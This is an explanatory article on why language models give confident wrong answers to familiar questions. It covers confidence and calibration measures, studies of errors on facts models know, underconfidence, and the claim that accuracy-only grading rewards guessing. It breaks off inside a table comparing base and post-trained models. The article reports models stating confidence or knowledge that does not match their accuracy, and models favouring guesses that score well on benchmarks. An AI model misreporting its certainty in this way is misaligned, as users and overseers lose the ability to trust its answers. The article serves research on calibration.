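# Why AI models become certain of wrong answers on familiar questions, and whether they can correct themselves

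## What confidence, calibration and familiar questions mean

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a vast body of text how to continue a passage. Its makers then adapt it to answer questions and carry out tasks. These models answer many questions correctly, but they also give false answers in the same fluent and assured manner. Some of these false answers are to ordinary questions, close in subject and form to the text the model learned from, where a user has little reason to doubt the reply. A confident error is a wrong answer that a model gives with high confidence. Researchers disagree about what causes confident errors, whether further use or training can entrench them, and whether a model can find them without outside help.

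Developers build these systems in two steps. They first train a base model only to predict text. They then turn it into an assistant through post-training, which uses example dialogues, human preferences between answers, or automatic grades.

### Three readings of confidence

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and everything it has written so far. The software then takes the likeliest token or makes a weighted random draw. For a question x and an answer y of T tokens, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

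p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

This output probability is the most direct measure of confidence, but it needs adjusting. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 scores their product, 0.72, and longer answers score lower just because they are longer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes the usual correction, which takes the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens. The same two-token answer then scores 0.85. For questions with a fixed list of options, *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides the probability of the chosen option by the total for all the options. If the chosen option has probability 0.3 and the total is 0.4, the confidence is 75%.

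The second reading is stated confidence, which is what the model replies, such as "80%" or "fairly sure", when someone asks how sure it is. Users can see this reply but rarely see the underlying probabilities. But the reply is generated text, and as *ConfTuner* (2025) points out, ordinary training does not explicitly teach a model to match it to the chance of being right. Direct ratings can also be incoherent. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) had six open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download), with 4 to 70 billion parameters, rate the four options of multiple-choice questions one at a time. Only one option could be right, so the ratings should have summed to 100%, but the average totals ran from roughly 135% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. One of their methods combines the two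 readings by asking whether a given answer is correct and taking the probability of the word "true" in the reply. Xie and colleagues do the same with "Yes" and "No".

A third way to measure confidence is to check how often repeated answers agree. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) draws 50 answers, or samples, to the same question and groups them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If 35 of the 50 say Paris, the confidence is 70%. This works for free text, where one idea has many wordings, but it requires 50 runs. It also measures only consistency, so a model that repeats one mistake in all 50 samples scores 100%. Varied answers are ambiguous too, because the model may not know the fact or the question may have several good answers.

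These readings can differ for the same answer, and researchers have not settled which to trust. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists some comparisons that favour stated confidence, some that favour output probabilities on less common questions, and some that favour agreement among samples. It also shows that the ranking can change with how the comparison is measured. A claim that a model "was 95% sure" therefore means little unless the reader knows how that confidence was measured.

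### Calibration and its measures

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be right. Formally, a model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p,

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p

The definition concerns groups of answers. It does not tell anyone which 20 of the 100 are wrong.

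The commonest measure of a departure from this ideal is expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts N answers into groups, called bins, of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin Bₘ, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its bin:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and its confidence takes only two values.

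| Confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Wrong if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 (80%) | 12 | 3 |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 16 | 16 |

The upper bin has a gap of 0.15 and the lower bin has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. The model is overconfident because its average confidence is 81% but its accuracy is only 72%.

A perfectly calibrated model would still get about 3 of the 60 answers in the table wrong at 95% confidence, because 95% confidence means being wrong 5% of the time. If it answered a million questions a day at that level, it would make about 50,000 confident errors a day and still be perfectly calibrated. Overconfidence is measured by the errors beyond the expected number, which here are the other 9. A list of striking mistakes, however long, cannot show overconfidence unless someone also counts the answers that were equally confident and right.

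The example also shows that improving calibration is different from correcting answers. Lowering the confidence on the 60 answers from 95% to 80% brings the ECE to zero, but all 28 wrong answers stay wrong.

ECE has a known weakness. A model that attached 72% to every one of the 100 answers would also score zero, though its confidence would no longer help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. The Brier score guards against this. It is the average squared distance between the confidence p̂ᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

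Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (p̂ᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. The original model scores 0.206, the uniform 72% scores 0.202, and the relabelled version, with 80% and 60%, scores 0.192. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) explains that the Brier score, unlike ECE, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that true probabilities earn the best score. ECE also changes with the choice of bins.

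Another measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the confidence values. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one. In the example, AUROC is 0.62 both before and after the relabelling. A confidence signal can be good at picking out errors even when its percentages are far off.

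Makers of leading models publish little calibration data. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports on nine recent models and model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Most published measurements come from open-weight models, many of them far smaller than the leading systems of late 2026.

### What counts as a familiar question

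Machine-learning researchers call an input in-distribution when it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution when it does not. The boundary is fairly clear for a classifier trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, but not for a model trained on much of the internet. *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that the size of the training corpora makes it hard to say what a model has not seen. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoided this problem by training a toy model from scratch on machine-written stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, so that any typo would be new to it. Outsiders cannot check what would be new to a commercial assistant whose maker keeps its training data private.

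Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, propose calling an input out-of-distribution for a given stage of training if it is unlikely under that stage's data. A programming task in an odd format may be familiar from the base model's training but unfamiliar from post-training. If this mismatch makes the model fail, the problem is in following instructions, and more programming knowledge would not fix it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also counts the scoring rule as part of the distribution, so a model may do well on a test that resembles its training data and fail when the goal changes.

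A question is in-distribution, or familiar, when it resembles the training data in subject and form. This definition is loose but workable, and it allows a familiar question to have an unfamiliar answer. A model's training data includes many questions like "Who directed this film?", but it may name the director of one obscure film only once, or never.

Researchers have long considered familiar questions the safe case. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) warned that systems could be confident but wrong in conditions unlike their training. Its example was a speech recogniser trained on clean recordings that made confident errors on noisy ones. Ovadia and colleagues then measured the effect across images, text and advertising data. Adjusting a model's confidence on held-out data gave good calibration on test data from the same source, but the calibration failed as they distorted the inputs.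 Most of the methods they tried on handwritten digits also gave high confidence to pictures that were not digits. A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), still linked overconfident errors to changes of domain, rare cases and adversarial input.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect base models to be well calibrated. Suppose a model puts 70% on its favoured answer across a set of questions and is right on 60% of them. Shifting some probability away from those answers would improve its predictions of the text, and Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument holds only if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up at each answer. That is plausible when the answer is a capital city, but less so when it takes a long calculation. In more than 650 evaluations, on models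 of up to 72 billion parameters, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated. Step-by-step reasoning on mathematics often disrupted this calibration, and so did many forms of post-training.

Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that large image classifiers were overconfident even on test data from the same source as their training data. Language models have a further problem, because the wrong answer can be familiar too. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked six models about film directors, singers and the birthplaces of basketball players, using Wikipedia statistics as a proxy for frequency in the training data. When GPT-3.5, an older ChatGPT model, was wrong, it named a better-known person or place than the right answer in roughly 40% to 70% of cases. On films and songs, all six models were more confident in wrong answers that Wikipedia mentions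 more often alongside the film or song.

*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports a starker pattern in multiple-choice questions, where average confidence stayed between about 0.54 and 0.59 while accuracy fell from 0.45 for little-known choices to 0.03 for famous ones. An accuracy of 3% suggests questions that set famous names against the right answer, so the result is a poor guide to everyday error rates, but it does show that confidence did not track accuracy. Familiarity still helps calibration on the whole. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), one estimate of ECE was 0.18 on in-distribution questions and 0.31 on others, before the paper's correction. Even the lower figure means a large average gap between confidence and accuracy, 18 percentage points.

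### Where confidence can feed on itself

In a self-confirming loop, a model's output returns to it as evidence or reward and raises its confidence in that same output.

The shortest loop occurs within a single answer. In the product formula above, every factor after the first depends on tokens the model has already written, so a wrong intermediate result becomes a premise for the next step. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that an overconfident early error often leads to a wrong final answer, and that measuring only at the end doesn't show where the error began. A new sample starts without the previous answer's tokens, so repeated sampling can expose an error caused by one unlucky token, but not a mistake that most samples share.

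When a user asks a follow-up question, the model's earlier answer is still in the conversation and can influence the reply until the conversation is cleared. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models rate an answer more highly when it appears as their own than when a user supplies it. A debate among copies of one model can have a similar effect, because each copy reads answers from the same model and may treat them as independent support.

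Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in 60% of samples and the right one in 40%, and its developer trains it on the majority answer as if that were correct. Training pushes the wrong answer's share from 60% towards 100%, although the model has received no new information about the question. Researchers call this shift in probability towards answers a model already prefers "sharpening". It helps where the majority answer is right and does harm where it is wrong. Because training changes the model itself, the effect persists for every later user.

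### Internal and external checks

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes checks by the source of the feedback. In an internal check, or self-check, a model reviews its answer using only its own knowledge and reasoning. External feedback comes from a search, a program run, a person or another model. The distinction matters because external feedback can add information the model lacks. For example, running a piece of code can reveal a failure that the model did not predict. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a self-check can share the blind spots of the reasoning under review.

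Feedback from other models is harder to classify as outside feedback or self-checking. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) groups tools, separately trained verifiers and debates among several instances of a model as outside feedback. But copies of one model all contain the same information, so a debate among them is closer to a self-check. A separately trained model falls in between, because it may have information the first model lacks but may also have learned the same errors from similar text. Probes, which are small classifiers that read a property such as likely correctness from a model's internal activity, are also hard to classify. Their signal comes from inside the model, but researchers usually need answers already marked right or wrong to train them.

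### The rival views

One explanation for false certainty is that training and tests reward a firm guess over an admission of doubt. Another is that a model treats its own words as evidence, so its confidence grows as it writes and talks. A third is that training on a model's own answers can entrench a mistake. All three could be true, and the dispute is largely over how much each explains. Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Some expect to find a sign of the error inside the model, or to have the model find the error by checking its own work. Others would provoke dissent among samples, copies or different models, and still others trust only outside checks. The choice of remedy depends largely on whether a model that is certain and wrong still holds the information that would correct it. Wang and colleagues point out that no adjustment of a model can supply a fact that appeared after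 its training and that nothing in its input reveals. The model may well hold the right answer to a familiar question, so the internal remedies have their best chance there.

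## How often models are certain and wrong about things they know

To show that a model is certain and wrong about something it knows, an experimenter must also get the right answer from the same model under other conditions. A confident wrong answer alone is not enough, because the model may have learned a falsehood or never been exposed to the fact.

### Testing knowledge and certainty separately

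Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sort a model's factual errors along two axes. One is whether the model has the knowledge to answer correctly, and the other is how certain it is of the wrong answer. Crossing them gives four kinds of error, each with its own name:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

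The main experiments used three open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Mistral, Llama and Gemma) and two collections of short factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Each model answered every question six times, once by taking the most likely token at each step and five times with some randomness. The researchers counted a fact as known if all six answers matched the reference answer and as unknown if none did. They set aside the rest, less than 6% of the questions. By this test, the models knew about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and about a third of the Natural Questions answers.

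The researchers asked the models the known questions again, with different opening instructions. Some openings asked for accurate answers, and others imitated a hesitant user. One, written with deliberate typing errors, described two students who only needed to pass a test. The models got between 3% and 14% of the known questions wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the opening. Llama had named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but after an instruction to be truthful and accurate it named the Arctic fox. The later prompts gave one worked example instead of the three in the knowledge test, and this change of format may account for some of the errors.

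Six right answers out of six are good evidence that a model knows a fact. The "unknown" label is weaker, because a different wording might have brought the answer out. Simhi and colleagues therefore checked both labels by steering, which means changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. They averaged the activations recorded at right answers and at wrong answers, and added a multiple of the difference to the activations a during a new answer:

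a′ = a + α × (average at right answers − average at wrong answers)

The factor α sets the strength of the steering. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the answer. It corrected up to 22% of errors on known facts and under 8% of errors on unknown ones, which supports sorting errors into these two groups. The result is weaker evidence about any single question, because steering left around four in five errors on known facts uncorrected.

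Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between that token and the next most likely one, and how much the meaning varied across repeated samples. For each measure, they set the cut-off that best separated wrong answers from right ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were above the certainty cut-off, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. A Gemma model with 27 billion parameters also made such errors, at similar levels of certainty.

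These percentages are shares of errors, and errors were uncommon. Under everyday prompts, the Mistral base model got about 5% of its known TriviaQA questions wrong, and about 18% of those errors counted as certain by the first-token measure. That is roughly 9 high-certainty errors per 1,000 known questions. On Natural Questions, the figures were about 9% and 40%, or roughly 36 per 1,000. These rates are approximate because the two percentages are averaged over different sets of prompts.

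A cut-off chosen this way can also be low, so answers counted as "certain" may not be very certain. *HACK* builds on *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers that set its cut-offs in the same way. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* coined the name CHOKE, for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence", and found that 10% to 40% of errors on known facts passed the cut-off. In one of its tests of the Mistral base model, the cut-off was a first-token probability of just 0.5, and about 20% of the model's errors were above it. In the version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, about 20% of the errors had a probability of 0.9 or more, which is closer to what most people would call certainty.

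The earlier paper used only two openings, the one about the students and another in the voice of a child with a school project, so odd prompts could have caused the errors. *HACK* partly addresses this by using 56 plainer prompts, which human raters judged neutral in a small study. It also tests whether confident errors are just noise, in which case a new prompt would produce a new set of them. On Natural Questions, by the first-token measure, 26% to 41% of the confident errors made under either of two prompts were made under both, compared with 5% to 14% for random sets of errors of the same size. A given model therefore repeatedly makes confident errors on some questions, even though it can answer them.

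### Errors that leave probability on the right answer

Another way to look for knowledge behind an error is to inspect the probabilities at the moment the model answers. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, did this for nine instruction-tuned models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. An answer can have several names, so they added up the probabilities of every token v that could begin an accepted name for the right answer:

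P_mass = Σ p(v | question), over all such tokens v

In one example, the right answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model split a total probability of 0.50 across different forms of that answer, including 0.244 on "Saint", 0.115 on "St" and 0.131 on "C". The most likely single token was "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, at 0.312. Software that always picks the most likely token therefore chose "Mos", even though the right answer had more probability in total. This splitting was most common in small models and base models. In the larger instruction-tuned models, the right answer's probability was usually on one token, but a wrong token had a higher probability.

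Yeom and colleagues call a wrong output a commitment failure if P_mass was at least 0.2. These failures made up 16% of wrong outputs in the smallest models, 41% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47% in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger models made fewer errors overall but more commitment failures. Out of 3,000 questions, the Llama model with 1 billion parameters had 401 commitment failures and the one with 70 billion had 780.

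Most of these cases are weak evidence that the model had the answer. In about 80% of them, the first token matched the right answer but the rest did not. For example, one model answered "Adam Levine" when the right answer was Adam Smith. The probability on "Adam" counts towards the right answer, though the model may have been predicting "Adam Levine" from the start. Counting only cases where the first token was already wrong, the share falls to between 2.9% and 10.2% of wrong outputs. It still rises with model size in both families, except that it levels off at 6% in the two largest Qwen models.

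A commitment failure also differs from a certain error. If the right answer holds 20% of the probability, no wrong answer can hold more than 80%, so a model that puts 97% on a wrong first token can never count as a commitment failure, even if it answers the same question correctly under another prompt. Where the first token was wrong, its average probability was 0.31 in the smallest Qwen model and 0.57 in the largest, so many of these errors are closer to hesitation than to certainty. The 16–47% found by Yeom and colleagues and the 9–43% in *HACK* are similar ranges, but they measure different things. The newer result also shows that the probability on the wrong first token grew with model size in instruction-tuned models but stayed near 0.30 in base models, which suggests that post-training caused the growth.

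### The leading models

None of these experiments included a leading commercial model. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested some, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To find out whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They counted the fact as known only if the model also answered four separate questions correctly without that text. Two of the four reversed the fact, for example by naming a venue and asking which band played its first concert there.

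GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of the facts when they answered without reasoning first. Reasoning first let models recall 40% to 65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The test was strict, because a model failed a fact if it missed any one of the four questions, and the test did not measure certainty. Still, the results show that large models also make errors on facts they have stored.

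Newer models still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered each question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when the score required four right answers in a row on each of a family's four variants, 16 in total.

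Part of that fall is expected from repetition alone, since a model with an independent 1% chance of failing each run would get through 16 runs without a failure only about 85% of the time. But across the 18 models, only about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right. The other half came from questions it got wrong on all six runs, which repeated sampling would not have corrected. Kelly and colleagues measured consistency, so they do not report how confident the models were.

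Whether a wrong answer expresses doubt is indirect evidence of how certain the model was. An AI judge found doubt or alternative answers in 39% of the wrong answers from Anthropic's models, 14% from Google's and 7% from OpenAI's. A second judge found lower rates but ranked the companies in the same order. Most of the wrong answers therefore showed no doubt. Nobody checked the right answers for doubt, so it is unknown whether these models hedge more when they are wrong.

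As in *HACK*, the models often failed despite evidently having the skill. Among the twelve best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed variant out of four, and the model solved the other three on every run. Solving one picture does not prove that the model could solve another, however. In 8% of wrong answers, the models either accepted a false premise or answered a familiar version of the question, for example by giving the textbook solution to a riddle whose key condition the testers had changed.

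Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a panel of older models had failed, so their error rates are higher than everyday use would produce. About three quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images, which have little to do with remembered facts. The studies differ on how often models make the same mistakes, which bears on whether they can correct each other. In Kelly and colleagues' study, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial question. In *HACK*, different models mostly erred on different facts, with overlap scores of 0.09 to 0.16, where 1 would mean identical sets of errors.

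### Whether confident errors are fragile

If confident errors were fragile, a small disturbance could expose them. *False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) tested this on three open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each question, Okutomi added slight random noise 40 times to the numbers that represent the question inside the model, and measured how far the model's internal state moved relative to the size of the noise. The state should move more when an answer is fragile.

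Confident errors appear to be about as stable as confident right answers, though the result was inconclusive for one of the three models. The states behind confident errors moved 2.2%, 6.1% and 0.4% more than those behind confident right answers. Okutomi had treated any difference within 10% as too small to matter in practice. The whole margin of error fell within that range for two models, but it reached 13.2% for the other, a Llama model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

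However, the test used only one small level of noise, and it tracked movement inside the model without checking whether the answer changed. Rewording a question disturbs the model much more. *HACK* shows that changing the opening of a prompt can turn a right answer into a wrong one, but also that confident errors often survive a change of prompt. A confident error may therefore persist under noise and some rewordings but disappear when a prompt brings out the stored answer.

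Okutomi also tried to reduce confident errors by letting a model decline to answer. Okutomi gave GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model from OpenAI, 532 yes-or-no factual questions. When it had to answer every question, it got 63.9% right (about 340) and 21.1% wrong with a stated confidence of at least 80% (about 112). When it was told to check its uncertainty first and allowed to abstain, these confident errors fell to 6.4% of all questions (about 34). But it answered only 57.1% of the questions, and its right answers fell to about 205.

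The model became only slightly better at choosing which questions to answer, as its accuracy on those it answered rose from 63.9% to 67.4%. A stricter gate required it to report specific obstacles, such as a vague comparison or a need for current data, and to answer only if it found none. On 335 held-out questions, this lowered confident errors to 1.5%. The model answered half of the questions and was right on 49.7% of those, no better than a coin toss. It still answered about a quarter of all the questions wrongly, but almost never with high confidence, so the gate mainly lowered its stated confidence. Adding a 75% confidence threshold raised accuracy to 80%, but the model then answered only 13.4% of the questions.

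Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the penalty for abstaining. Okutomi scored answers by squared error, which gives a 50% guess a penalty of 0.25. The self-critical instruction did better than forced answers when abstentions were also penalized 0.25, but worse when the penalty was 0.40.

### Evidence of underconfidence

Models can also be less confident than their accuracy warrants. The clearest case on factual questions is in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 2,226 dated facts about the American economy, such as the inflation rate in a given month, and offered three or four possible values for each. They separately asked the model whether it knew the value or was guessing. After they removed the facts GPT-5 could get right by repeating the previous month's figure, it picked the right value for 76% of the rest but said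 it knew only 38%. It was right on 61% of the facts it said it did not know, compared with about 27% expected by chance.

Some of this underclaiming may be reasonable, since picking 3.0% from a short list is easier than recalling it, and a model might fairly call the choice a guess. But when the researchers told GPT-5 to answer as if on a past date, its claims of prior knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed. In the same study, Llama-3.3-70B overclaimed. Its accuracy fell to chance on facts dated after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know such facts up to early 2023. A single model's statements about its knowledge can therefore be poor evidence of what it does or doesn't know, and Qian and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure a model's knowledge from its answers.

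Forecasting also provides anecdotal cases. FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model. The agent had to estimate the probability that voters would cast more than 1.3 million ballots in New York's 2025 mayoral election. It multiplied the 1.1 million ballots from the primary by the historical ratio of 1.22 and got 1.34 million, but then called the ratio unstable and put the probability at 25%. More than 2 million people voted. On another question, the agent worked out how the UN Security Council might adopt a ceasefire resolution, but gave that outcome a probability of 8%. The Council adopted one that way.

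These examples come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts, so they don't show how often it is underconfident. Even when a forecaster is well calibrated, events it gives an 8% chance will sometimes happen. The agent was also overconfident in one of the audited forecasts. It gave an 85% chance that the Argentine peso would depreciate by at least 8% by the end of the year, but the peso depreciated by about 5%. Predicting future events also differs from recalling known facts. Still, the election case shows that a model can reach a sound conclusion and then assign a probability that contradicts it.

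Recent models also seem to underrate their general abilities. Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don't know who they are*, had models estimate their own scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a measure of overall ability. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, and Claude Haiku 5.5, a much smaller one, gave themselves similar scores. The models barely revised their estimates even when they could use the web and test themselves. Variengien suggests that a model's view of itself may come more from older descriptions of AI in its training text than from its own performance. He describes this work as quick experiments, and the results concern general ability, not confidence in particular answers.

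In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, every model tested was overconfident about whether it would succeed at a specific task, although most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks.

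## The view that training rewards certainty

Most of the wrong answers that Kelly and colleagues collected from leading models expressed no doubt. One explanation is that developers train and select models in ways that reward confident guesses.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this view in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and explain it in two steps. After pretraining, the text prediction that produces a base model, the model can only guess at some facts. Later training and testing then reward it for guessing.

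### Why a base model makes things up

Kalai and colleagues compare writing an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid. In their "is-it-valid" test, half the examples are true statements from the training text, and half are random picks from a set E of plausible errors. Any language model can serve as the judge. It labels a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The share of statements it mislabels, err_iiv, sets a floor under the share of errors in its own writing, err:

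err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the cut-off and their actual share of the training text.

In the proof, false statements above the cut-off are mislabelled as true. Each takes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output, so the share of false statements mislabelled cannot exceed the share of output they make up. True statements below the cut-off are mislabelled as false. If these make up 30% of the training text, a calibrated model must also place 30% of its output below the cut-off. True statements there can make up at most |V|/|E| of the model's total output, so the rest of the 30% must be errors. The factor of 2 appears because true and false statements each make up half of the test.

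A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid replies to wrong ones, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. A well-calibrated model that mislabels 10% of birthday statements must therefore get at least 19% of birthdays wrong. Base models tend to be well calibrated, so δ, the measure of miscalibration, is usually small. A base model that never erred would have to be badly calibrated, as a model that answers every question with "I don't know" is.

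Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has not seen. For such facts, the minimum error rate depends on the share that appear exactly once in the training data. This follows from Alan Turing's result that the share of items seen once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated learner can come close to this minimum, so in their simplified setting rarity need not cause many more errors than that.

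This first step explains why models make errors, but not why they are certain of them. A calibrated model that has never seen someone's birthday should give each date a probability of at most about 1 in 365. It may still answer with a date, but the low probability would show that the date was a guess. Near-certainty about such a guess would have to come from a later stage of training.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

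Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found this kind of grading in nine of ten widely used tests. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a flawed answer.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version in *Nature*, gives an example from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost all of them and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy and so would rank higher on most leaderboards.

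Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points, and a model that answers with confidence p can expect to score:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3

| Confidence | Expected score | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
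| 60% | −0.60 | Abstain |
| 75% | 0 | Either |
| 90% | 0.60 | Answer |
| 97% | 0.88 | Answer |

The scoring rule discourages low-confidence guesses but does not stop confident errors. A model that is 97% sure of a falsehood will still answer, and will lose 3 points. But the rule can expose overconfidence across many answers. If only 60% of the answers given at 97% confidence are right, they lose 0.6 points each on average, and the model would score higher by abstaining on all of them.

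Kalai and colleagues tried such rules on four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the stated stakes rose, but not often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero on SimpleQA, so a program that always replied "I don't know" would have beaten them.

The researchers then had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. This reduced errors, but it also reduced accuracy under ordinary grading, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the scoring rule, double-checking raised every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.)

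The experiment shows that accuracy scores penalize caution, but not that they made the models overconfident. Nobody trained one model under each scoring rule and compared the results. The causal claim depends on developers choosing data and methods by their effect on benchmark scores, which is a plausible but indirect link. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that models can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, even though some questions will always be unanswerable.

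### Facts that a model has seen many times

The theory predicts few errors on facts that training text repeats often, such as Einstein's birthday or the capitals of countries. This fits the finding by Simhi and colleagues that models usually answer correctly when they know a fact. The theory does less to explain why their models got 3% to 14% of known questions wrong under new prompts. In the simplified setting behind the birthday result, errors come from missing information, not from failing to recall a stored fact under some wordings.

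The general bound also covers errors with other causes, such as a model being poorly suited to a task. Asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Under the bound, a model that is bad at judging whether such answers are correct must also be bad at producing correct ones, but we can't use this to predict which familiar questions a given model will get wrong.

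The view also doesn't fully account for falsehoods that the training text repeats. Kalai and colleagues assume error-free text in their proofs and treat errors in the data only informally, as "garbage in, garbage out". If 97 of 100 passages on a question give the same false answer, an ideal predictor of that text will give that answer a probability of about 97%. A model trained on the text would likely be well calibrated to it but confidently wrong about the world, even if training didn't reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues note that post-training corrects some common misconceptions. But if the people or programs grading the answers mark a misconception as correct, post-training will reinforce it.

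### How confidence changes in post-training

If post-training turns guesses into certainties, a base model should be less certain of its errors than the assistant made from it. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, tested this by comparing five open-weight base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They measured confidence as the output probability adjusted for length, and counted a wrong answer as a confident error if its confidence was 95% or more. Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed 493.

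| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Right at 95%+ confidence, base | Right at 95%+ confidence, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

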